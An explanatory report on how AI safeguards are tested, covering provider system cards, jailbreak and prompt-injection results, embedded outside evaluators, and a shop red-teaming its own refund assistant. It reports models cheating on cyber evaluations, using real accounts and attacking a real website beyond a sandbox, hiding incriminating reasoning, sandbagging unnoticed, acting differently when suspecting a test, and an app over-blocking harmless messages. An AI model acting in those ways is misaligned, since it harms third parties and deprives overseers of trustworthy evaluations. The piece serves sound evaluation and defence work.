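A model update can stop a known attack from working or allow one that a filter used to block, so a tester's successes and failures can both go out of date.

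A test result can become uncertain within days if a model's safeguards change. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, including in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, without changing its name. Work in areas such as virology and toxicology was still blocked. The change doesn't necessarily make the model easier to jailbreak, since most of the lifted blocks may have affected only harmless questions. But FAR.AI's biology result applies to the stricter filter, and a new test is needed before citing it for the looser one.

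Whether earlier results still hold depends on what changed. After a new model generation or snapshot, testers should repeat the whole test, because any behaviour may have changed. After a change to a biology filter, they can start with the biology requests, and earlier results on fraud or prompt injection probably still hold. A result obtained with reasoning on does not apply to the same model with reasoning off.

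How long a measured refusal rate stays accurate varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 changed within a week, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave almost the same result in May and July. Before relying on an old refusal rate, a tester can repeat a sample of the original prompts, though a small sample will miss moderate changes. With 100 prompts and a refusal rate near 70%, the margin of error is about 13 points. A check of that size would probably have caught the changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but not Grok 4.7's decline.

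The number of times a tester retries a jailbreak should depend on how often it used to work. A jailbreak that succeeded in half of independent attempts would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If it succeeded in one attempt out of 20, the tester would need 59 consecutive failures for comparable evidence of a change.

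## What providers test before release

Before releasing a new model, a provider tests it to decide whether to release it and how much protection to put around it. Each of the largest providers makes these decisions under a safety framework it wrote itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. It also describes how Google checks whether a model has reached one of these levels and what Google plans to do if it has. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

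Reaching a level doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, including those for use inside the company, and released the model.

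A provider may therefore know that some jailbreaks still work and release the model anyway, because it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An outsider who then finds a jailbreak hasn't shown that the decision was wrong. To judge whether the decision was careful or merely convenient, outsiders need to know how much risk the provider was willing to accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its newest model has not crossed the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it.

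### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how well the safeguards restrict it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers them in separate sections, but news reports often confuse the two.

SecureBio did both kinds of test on GPT-6.2 Astra. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on a benchmark that measures how well an AI agent can get around the screening of DNA orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every request. The score is a good reason to have strong safeguards, but it doesn't show that a customer could get such help, and the refusals don't show that a jailbreak would fail.

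Testers lower the safeguards because refusals can hide ability. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 difficult biology questions and gets 30 of the others right. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers, which makes it look fairly harmless, but 60% if they are left out. The higher score better reflects the help available to someone who got past the safeguards. SecureBio leaves refusals out, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on its test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

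A benchmark score doesn't measure how much a model would help a person, so Anthropic also gives people tasks to do with it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without a model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15 days is an estimate, like GAO's "weeks or months", and the graders may not be good at judging how long the work would have taken without the model.

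Capability scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the test environment can score well without showing that it can break into a system.

OpenAI (2026) distinguished between the two kinds of test in a statement on 4 August, after two cyber evaluations by outside partners went wrong. It said that some such evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards to measure underlying capability and do not show how models ordinarily behave in public products. In one of the two evaluations, AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI identified 19 events in which they went further. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest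 involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulation. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

The other partner was Irregular, a security testing company. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

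Nobody jailbroke a model in either case, so the incidents are not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against users are weak. OpenAI's distinction is correct on that point, but the incidents are still relevant to the public product. The classifiers would probably have blocked some of the activity, but customers get a model with the same tendency to overstep. The model's own restraint matters more on tasks that no cyber classifier monitors.

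### Reading the security sections side by side

The table below compares attack tests that providers have published for recent models. OpenAI's injection results come from the Astra card, and its jailbreak result comes from OpenAI's account of that model's safeguards. VentureBeat reports the figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports the figure for Claude Fable 5. Google's row comes from the VentureBeat comparison mentioned in an earlier section.

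| Model | Attack | Attempts | Filters | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreaks | Not given | Probably off | OpenAI | 91.5% of requests refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections by an automated attacker | One | Not given | OpenAI | 99.79% of attempts resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 indirect injections from public competitions | 15 per scenario | On | Gray Swan with OpenAI | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
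| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections against an assistant using a graphical interface | Up to 200 | Off, then on | Reported by Anthropic | 78.6% off, 57.1% on |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive injections against a coding assistant | 200 per scenario | Not given | Reported by Anthropic | 0.41% |
| Gemini 3 | No prompt injection test published | | | | |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies. For example, if 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts could be as high as 56%. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 did far better.

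Google's documents concentrate on capability. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, the model card for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro discloses that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability. A travel agency choosing a model for its booking assistant could not learn from this disclosure how often a dishonest hotel could hijack the assistant.

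Journalists have tried to make this comparison, with mixed success. A table in an older VentureBeat article lists attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt and 0% with 200. More attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success, so the two figures must come from different tests. The 0% comes from tests in which the model operated a computer. The article labels the 4.7% a coding result but also gives it as the score on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, as does The Decoder, so the coding label is probably wrong. The same row lists 89% for GPT-5, but that figure comes from jailbreak tests by two outside security firms, while the 4.7% is an injection result that Anthropic published.

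OpenAI's Astra card gives Gray Swan's results for one, 10 and 15 attempts. It also includes a test in which an automated attacker adjusts its jailbreaks over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attack within the attacker's budget. The article's broader point, that Anthropic reported long campaigns of repeated attacks and OpenAI only single attempts, therefore no longer holds.

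### What a provider can see and change

A provider can measure what a safeguard contributes by running the same attack with it on and off. In the graphical test of Claude Opus 4.6, the extra safeguards cut the chance of a successful injection within 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. An outsider attacking the finished product would have seen only the 57.1% and could not have told how much of the resistance came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

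OpenAI ran a similar test of an instruction that tells the model when to ask the user before acting. It ran its models in simulated offices and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Without the instruction, these occurred in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With the instruction, which most users have, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Giving it to both models reduced the newer one's advantage from 15.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

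Anthropic can also compare two products that differ only in their safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes for the next generation. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

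When triggered, these safeguards can pass the request to an older, weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. Anthropic can see which model wrote each answer, which mattered when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, that the rest contained only general public information, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no bypass that produced dangerous content.

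The reply may be accurate, and only Anthropic has the logs to check it. But a user who asks Fable 5 for forbidden help still gets it if the fallback model provides it. The fallback model's outputs therefore count in an assessment of the product, though not in an assessment of Fable 5 alone.

Providers can also read a model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before an answer. OpenAI simulated what GPT-6 Astra would have done on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and had the reasoning checked for misbehaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Outsiders have neither those tasks nor that reasoning. The method is becoming somewhat less useful, however, because OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. A fall in flags can therefore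 mean that the model behaves better or that its notes reveal less, and OpenAI also relies on other tests to argue that behaviour has improved.

The most important advantage of testing before release is that a provider can fix a weakness before anyone can exploit it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. It adds that this change only partly made up for the lost resistance.

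### When an outside score is worse

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attempts in OpenAI's own suite, but Gray Swan's attacks had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt gives

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

for 15 independent attempts. Because some goals are harder than others, 3.1% is a ceiling. Repetition alone can't produce 8.5%. Nor can filters, because Gray Swan tested a version with its safeguards enabled. Gray Swan's attacks must have been better suited to Astra, or its scenarios harder to defend.

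OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23%, presumably the score of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suite, failures per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

If all attempts are equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures imply a success rate per attempt of about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, an improvement of only about three and a half times. OpenAI's suite uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to attack its other models and also uses to train them to resist. Gray Swan's attacks come from people competing for prizes. A model improves most against the attacker it was trained against, so the smaller but still real improvement in Gray Swan's figures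 is probably the better guide to how Astra will perform against unfamiliar attackers.

OpenAI is aware of the problem. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, and all the attacks in its multi-turn test, came from an attacker that was not used in training. Gray Swan's figure is not fully independent either, since OpenAI commissioned or at least took part in the test and published the result in its own system card.

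An older case shows a wider gap between a provider's results and an external tester's. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.2 Instant a score of 0.878 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, ran its own automated attacks on GPT-5.2 for about half an hour. A summary by Plushcap gives success rates of 4.3% for a baseline without jailbreaks, 61.0% for single-turn attacks and 78.5% for multi-turn attacks, but does not specify whether these are shares of goals or attempts. OpenAI's score comes from a fixed set of known attacks, whereas Promptfoo's software adapted its attacks to the model's replies. Both results can be right, but only Promptfoo's test resembles an attack by a person who keeps trying. Promptfoo was also advertising its software, and it is unclear how many of the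 responses it counted as successful attacks broke OpenAI's rules.

Internal and external tests can give opposite results about which of two models is safer. For the Astra card, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted easier targets, which the models were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than Sol did. The tests gave the models different opportunities to break the rules, and a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning a general rule. OpenAI had rightly cautioned in the card that a zero on two planted targets "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

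### The provider chooses the suite

A provider decides which tests to run, which models to compare and what to publish. These choices can make its models look good even if the provider is honest.

The choice of attacks can exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests partly from prompts that its attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. If two equally secure models are each defeated by 10% of all attacks, but not the same ones, a test made up entirely of attacks that beat the older model would give it a score of 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to do badly for this reason. If it built its cyber jailbreak set in the same way, part of the rise in refusals from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra comes from the selection of attacks. The multi-turn test, whose attackers had no part in training, is better evidence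 that Astra is more secure.

System cards mostly compare a model with the same company's earlier ones. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of its own Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which includes other companies' models. Comparisons with earlier models help a provider decide whether to release a new one, because the provider needs to know whether it is worse than the model already in use, but they are much less help to a customer choosing between providers.

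Older and newer scores may not be comparable even within one company. OpenAI warns readers not to compare a new card with an old one, because it changes its policies, judges and test data over time. It has also dropped two injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same problem with commonly used robustness tests in general. Replacing a test that every model passes is reasonable, but a retired test can no longer show that a later model has got worse, and Gemini and Claude models may not pass it so easily.

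Providers sometimes publish a model's safety report late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report, and critics said this broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Customers could therefore use the model but had no safety report from Google to check it against.

A system card can make a product look worse than it is as well as better. OpenAI points out that it deliberately builds many of its tests from cases its earlier models handled badly, so failure rates are higher than in ordinary use, and that it runs most of its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the finished product. The cards also report poor results, such as the lower jailbreak resistance of the GPT-6.2 models. A bigger problem than hidden results is that outsiders can't tell which tests a provider didn't run.

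### Outsiders with inside access

Providers can give external testers access before release. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers from CAISI and AISI access to models, filters and other internal material, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI also supplied internal policy guidance and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards.

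With this access, CAISI's researchers found two flaws in OpenAI's agent that the company's engineers had considered useless to an attacker because of other protections. The researchers then found a way to use them to take over another user's agent about half the time. AISI and CAISI also found a universal jailbreak in Claude so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. In 2026, AISI extended this work to the systems providers use to monitor models inside their own companies.

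SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly external testers have to work. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and four days later reported the weakness described in the previous section, a refusal rate of only 2.1% with the biology filters off. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model was released on 17 November. The 18 days between access and the final report were enough to find a serious weakness and confirm that the fix worked on the same benchmark, but left little time to look for ways around the fix. SecureBio's summary became public on 2 December, two weeks after the release.

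Some outside evaluators now stay longer at the companies whose models they test. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't block the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company on agreed subjects. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

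How much these limits matter depends on how the companies use them. Removing the wording of a working jailbreak protects the public, but removing the name of the affected product would leave readers unable to identify it, as with GAO's platforms A to D. A delay gives the provider time to repair a flaw, but if it lasts until the next model comes out, the finding is mostly of historical interest. An agreed scope can be more restrictive than removals or delays, since an assessor can't report on what it wasn't allowed to examine.

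Independent estimates can at least give critics evidence for challenging a provider's conclusions. In early November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to three times. Mowshowitz used the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of the company's thresholds, which would have been hard for an outsider to do with Anthropic's own figures alone.

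Outside testers may also find it harder to get access. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Stricter isolation would prevent another break-in to a real website, but if OpenAI grants fewer requests, outsiders will learn less about what its models can do.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their filters for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the products. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction hierarchy well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than Claude models did, while o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better.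 Each company had developed its tests on its own models, which probably gave those models an advantage, so Anthropic's favourable findings on o3 are more convincing.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Recent models often mention in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that this awareness fell from 26.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to under 10% for Opus 4.5. But among OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did.

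A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *s* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *a* the rate at which it misbehaves when it does, and *b* the rate when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, the provider measures a misbehavior rate of 1%. If the next version suspects a test in 99% of test cases, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The system card would show a tenfold improvement, although both versions would misbehave 10% of the time with users who gave them no reason to suspect a test.

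Nobody knows how closely real models fit this example. Many may behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and a model that refuses a dangerous request because it suspects a test has still refused. The effect should also vary with the kind of test. Results for a separate filter are unaffected, because a filter can't recognize that it is being tested. Results for the model's own refusals are less reliable, and results for how it behaves when left alone with tools are the least reliable. In capability tests, a model could even do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to try this, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

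It is hard to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested, because testers mostly see only what it writes down. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to stress that its measure of reasoning about graders covers only written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of tests but did not always mention it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

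Providers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using real work. OpenAI tried this in a simulation that used its employees' coding tasks, although it notes that these differ from its customers' tasks. External testers have an advantage that labs cannot easily copy. GAO's investigators typed their requests into ordinary paid accounts over several hours, which probably looked less like a test than a benchmark of a thousand similar prompts would.

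Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A Chinese-language article by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports OpenAI's observation that its GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model that mistakes a real warning for a trick may ignore it. In Irregular's evaluation, the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, so the model had good reason to treat what it found as part of a test. It attacked a real company's website because it mistook the site for part of the exercise.

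## What application developers can check for themselves

A provider finishes testing a model before most application developers have decided what to build with it. Suppose an online shop uses a hosted model to run a customer service assistant on its website, which can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop wrote the assistant's instructions, chose the documents it reads, and connected it to the order database and the payment system. The provider's system card covers none of these parts, so the shop has to test them itself.

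The shop's failures also look harmless to a provider. A $40 refund for shoes that a customer never sent back involves no dangerous subject, and the same refund would be right for a customer who did return them. Only the shop's policy and records show which case it is. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes the same gap in banking, where existing safety tests for AI agents cover prompt injection or general misuse, but not whether a bank's assistant acts safely when a caller lies about who they are. In the tests for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, agents were fairly good at refusing to produce sexual content or help with weapons, but worse at handling sensitive data and staying within their permissions.

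### How a check runs

The shop first decides what it has to protect, which is mainly its customers' data and its own money. It then writes down the outcomes it forbids, in terms that someone can check against the records:

- a customer sees an order from another person's account
- the assistant refunds an item that the policy excludes, or more than the customer paid
- a refund goes to a card or gift card that the policy doesn't allow
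- the assistant obeys an instruction in a product review or a supplier's document
- the assistant does unrelated work, such as writing code, at the shop's expense

The shop also needs tests of legitimate requests, because an assistant that refused every refund would avoid most of these outcomes and be useless.

Developers can test for well-known general attacks with a scanner, a program that sends prepared attacks to a chatbot and scores the replies, but they need to write tests for their application's own rules by hand. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o with 20 requests that an airline's policy forbade, running each four times. A well-known general jailbreak succeeded in 35.0% of attempts, a simulated customer who used no special tactics in 42.5%, and attacks designed around the airline's policy in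 70.0%. With only 20 requests, the difference between the first two figures may be chance, but a firm that tested only the general jailbreak would have seen half the success rate of the tailored attacks.

The shop can take some of its tests from published research. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) offers 100 attack scripts for ten common service situations, including refunds and billing disputes. Pai and Xian wrote 150 fraud scenarios and held back 43 of them. The shop can likewise hold back a few of its own tests and run them only after a repair, to see whether the repair works beyond the cases that prompted it.

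The tests should run on a copy of the whole application, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The shop should score the tests using the order database and payment log as well as the assistant's replies. In one transcript from *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on store returns and refunds, the assistant refused to send a customer a gift code, saying that gift cards needed an approval the account didn't have. When the customer then named a gift card already on file, the assistant refunded $129.99 to it.

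An assistant can issue a correct refund and still skip a required step. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in tests of telecom support, a standard assistant followed every required step in order in only 35.4% of the conversations that ended correctly. The shop's assistant might similarly refund the right customer without checking who they are, and the same omission could later let an impostor get a refund.

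Because replies vary, the shop should run each test several times. Nakash and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts from *n* runs with *c* successes:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the assistant issues a forbidden refund in one of four runs, the estimate is 25% for one attempt and 1 − 3 ÷ 6 = 50% for two.

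A person then reads a sample of the conversations, including some that the software passed, because the software can miss failures. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security firm NVISO built a deliberately weak chatbot that relied on the model to enforce its users' permissions, and tested it with the scanner Promptfoo. The scanner reported a pass rate of 93.33%, but a manual review found one more failure, which lowered the rate to 86.66%. These figures imply that there were only 15 tests. With a more persistent attack, the chatbot passed 11 of 15 tests (73.3%) instead of 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

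The shop should repeat the check after every model update and after any change to the instructions, documents or tools. A new rule about holiday returns can contradict an old one even if the model stays the same.

### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

These three open-source tools measure different things. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists them among the most widely used for automated red teaming.

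| Tool | Owner | What it measures | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | How often known attacks in each category work | Mostly fixed rules, such as searches for certain words |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Whether an attacking model can reach a goal that the tester sets | A language model |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, which agreed to buy the company in March 2026 | Whether an application passes tests that its makers choose, including tests of permissions | Rules or a language model |

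Although people often use garak on bare models, it can test any dialogue system, according to *garak* (2024). The shop could therefore use it to test the finished assistant. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) notes that garak saves every prompt and response along with the judge's verdict, which makes manual review easier. PyRIT can add a written explanation of each verdict.

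A scanner's percentages depend heavily on its judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept garak's attacks and the models' replies the same but replaced garak's judge with a language model. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, garak's judge was right 2.0% of the time. Across the 22 categories, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 89% for the language model.

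Replacing every judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14, but replacing only the few worst added 15 cents and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The original judge was still better in four categories. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a third model, which agreed with a human reader on 93% of 200 replies. Even if the shop trusts none of the judges, it can have two of them score every conversation and have a person read the ones on which they disagree.

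All three owners also make or sell AI models, so their tools may not be independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying it uses garak as "a highest-priority assessment" of its own models before release. A good garak score for an Nvidia model may therefore partly reflect preparation for that test.

Promptfoo's position is more awkward because many of its users test OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) plans to build the tool into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo, who founded the company, promise that the tool will stay open source and keep supporting many providers. They report that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use it.

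OpenAI's ownership of the scanner makes little difference to the shop's own check, because the shop writes the forbidden outcomes, can inspect the code and can choose another company's model as the judge. Ownership matters more if the shop uses the scanner's default tests to choose between OpenAI and a competitor, because OpenAI would then have an interest in which attacks those tests include. In that case, the shop should also run a second scanner.

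### How the application changes the result

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 ready-made chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, didn't check whether the conversation history they passed to the model was genuine. A visitor could forge part of that history so that their own words looked like the assistant's replies or, in most of these plugins, like the site's instructions to the model.

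To measure the effect, the researchers simulated the AI assistant of a water bottle shop and tried to make it send staff a notification with a malicious link. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack failed in all 30 runs when the visitor could write only as a visitor, but succeeded in all 30 when the simulated plugin accepted a forged history. Stricter instructions made no difference to this attack, but they did help against another, in which the visitor tried to get free programming work. When the instructions explicitly prohibited coding, no attempt by an ordinary visitor succeeded on any of the 11 models.

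Kaya and colleagues also examined 100 real shops that used the most popular plugin. In 13 of them, the assistant could repeat details from customer reviews, so a stranger might be able to plant instructions in a review. The plugin's maker fixed the forgery problem after the researchers reported it.

A well-designed application can also reduce the risk. In *TACT-Bench*, assistants took unauthorised actions in 17.3% of attacked conversations without a defence, 8.4% with a guard on their tools and 6.6% with a guard based on the store's policy. Even with the policy guard, in another 23.3% of conversations assistants failed to complete a resolution that the store allowed. *PolicyGuide* reports that its redesigned workflow cut successful attacks from 20.0% to 8.7% of attempts. The workflow requires evidence from a tool before certain actions, so a customer's claim to have returned a parcel doesn't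 count until the assistant finds the return in the records.

### False information in compliance documents

The shop's assistant also reads documents that other companies write, such as suppliers' product sheets. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested the effect of injecting instructions into such material. They had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, including safety summaries and customs forms. The injections succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 attempts.

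| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |

The last three models are small as well as open-weight, so the table doesn't show that open weights themselves make a model vulnerable. The version of Claude is uncertain because the paper's list of models gives "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" instead.

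The averages combine very different success rates for different types of payload, meaning the instructions in the injected text. Claude never obeyed a command to override its original instructions, and it left out required information in 5% of attempts. But it falsified information in 45% of attempts, and GPT-4o did so every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal request. A sheet that gives the wrong return period for a kettle could therefore fool the shop's assistant even if the model ignores obvious commands.

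The 45% may be too high, because a program scored the documents by searching for known pieces of text. In one case, Claude used the correct price and added a warning that quoted the false one, so a search for the false price could have counted this as a successful attack. In another case, Claude noticed an attempt to leak a confidential reference number but still leaked it by printing the number in its warning.

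The model made the biggest difference in this study, but the application mattered too. Injections in the source document succeeded in 57.0% of attempts, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. Attempts to suppress information succeeded 27% of the time in maintenance orders and 78% in quality reports. A shop can reduce the danger by having its software take prices and return periods from its own database.

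### Consumer apps and the API

A developer who tries a few harmful requests in ChatGPT's app learns little about an assistant that uses OpenAI's API. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, compared app and API access in May and June 2026. The researchers ran 420 attacks of up to 20 turns in English and French, covering six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill, including incitement to violence and the bullying of children. One open-weight model wrote all the attacks and another judged the replies.

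| Product | API: share of attacks that succeeded | Consumer app: share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Each percentage comes from 60 attacks, so the small differences for Gemini and Claude may be due to chance. The difference for ChatGPT is larger, but the researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while OpenAI's app mostly gave their free account GPT-5.3-mini. They therefore can't tell whether the app's safeguards or its model caused the difference. Meta's app blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at a harmless opening message, so a shop with a similar filter would turn away many honest customers.

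Steel and colleagues argue that an application that adds no protection inherits the model's behaviour through the API. They didn't test any outside company's application, and they reached the API through an intermediary that may have affected the results. Their argument is reasonable for harmful text, but it doesn't cover the shop's refunds, because tools and documents can add risks that the API alone doesn't have.

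### The provider's evaluation and the shop's check

| | Provider's evaluation | Shop's check |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model, with or without the provider's safeguards | The assistant with its instructions, documents, tools and permissions |
| Attacker assumed | Anyone from an ordinary user to a skilled criminal | A dishonest customer, or someone who writes a review or product sheet |
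| Access | The model's weights and reasoning, filter settings and usage logs | The shop's code, records and tool logs, plus the model's replies |
| Harms covered | Severe misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and general prompt injection | Wrong refunds, exposed orders and misuse of the assistant |
| Sample size | Often thousands of cases | Perhaps a few dozen tests, each run several times |
| Timing | Mostly before the model's release | Before launch and after every change to the model or application |
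| Decision served | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | Whether to launch the assistant, and what it may do without staff approval |

The shop's assistant can fail its own check even if the model did well in the provider's evaluation. For example, if the order tool shows any order to anyone who enters its number, a customer who mistypes one digit can see a stranger's address, even though the model did what the customer asked and nobody attacked it.

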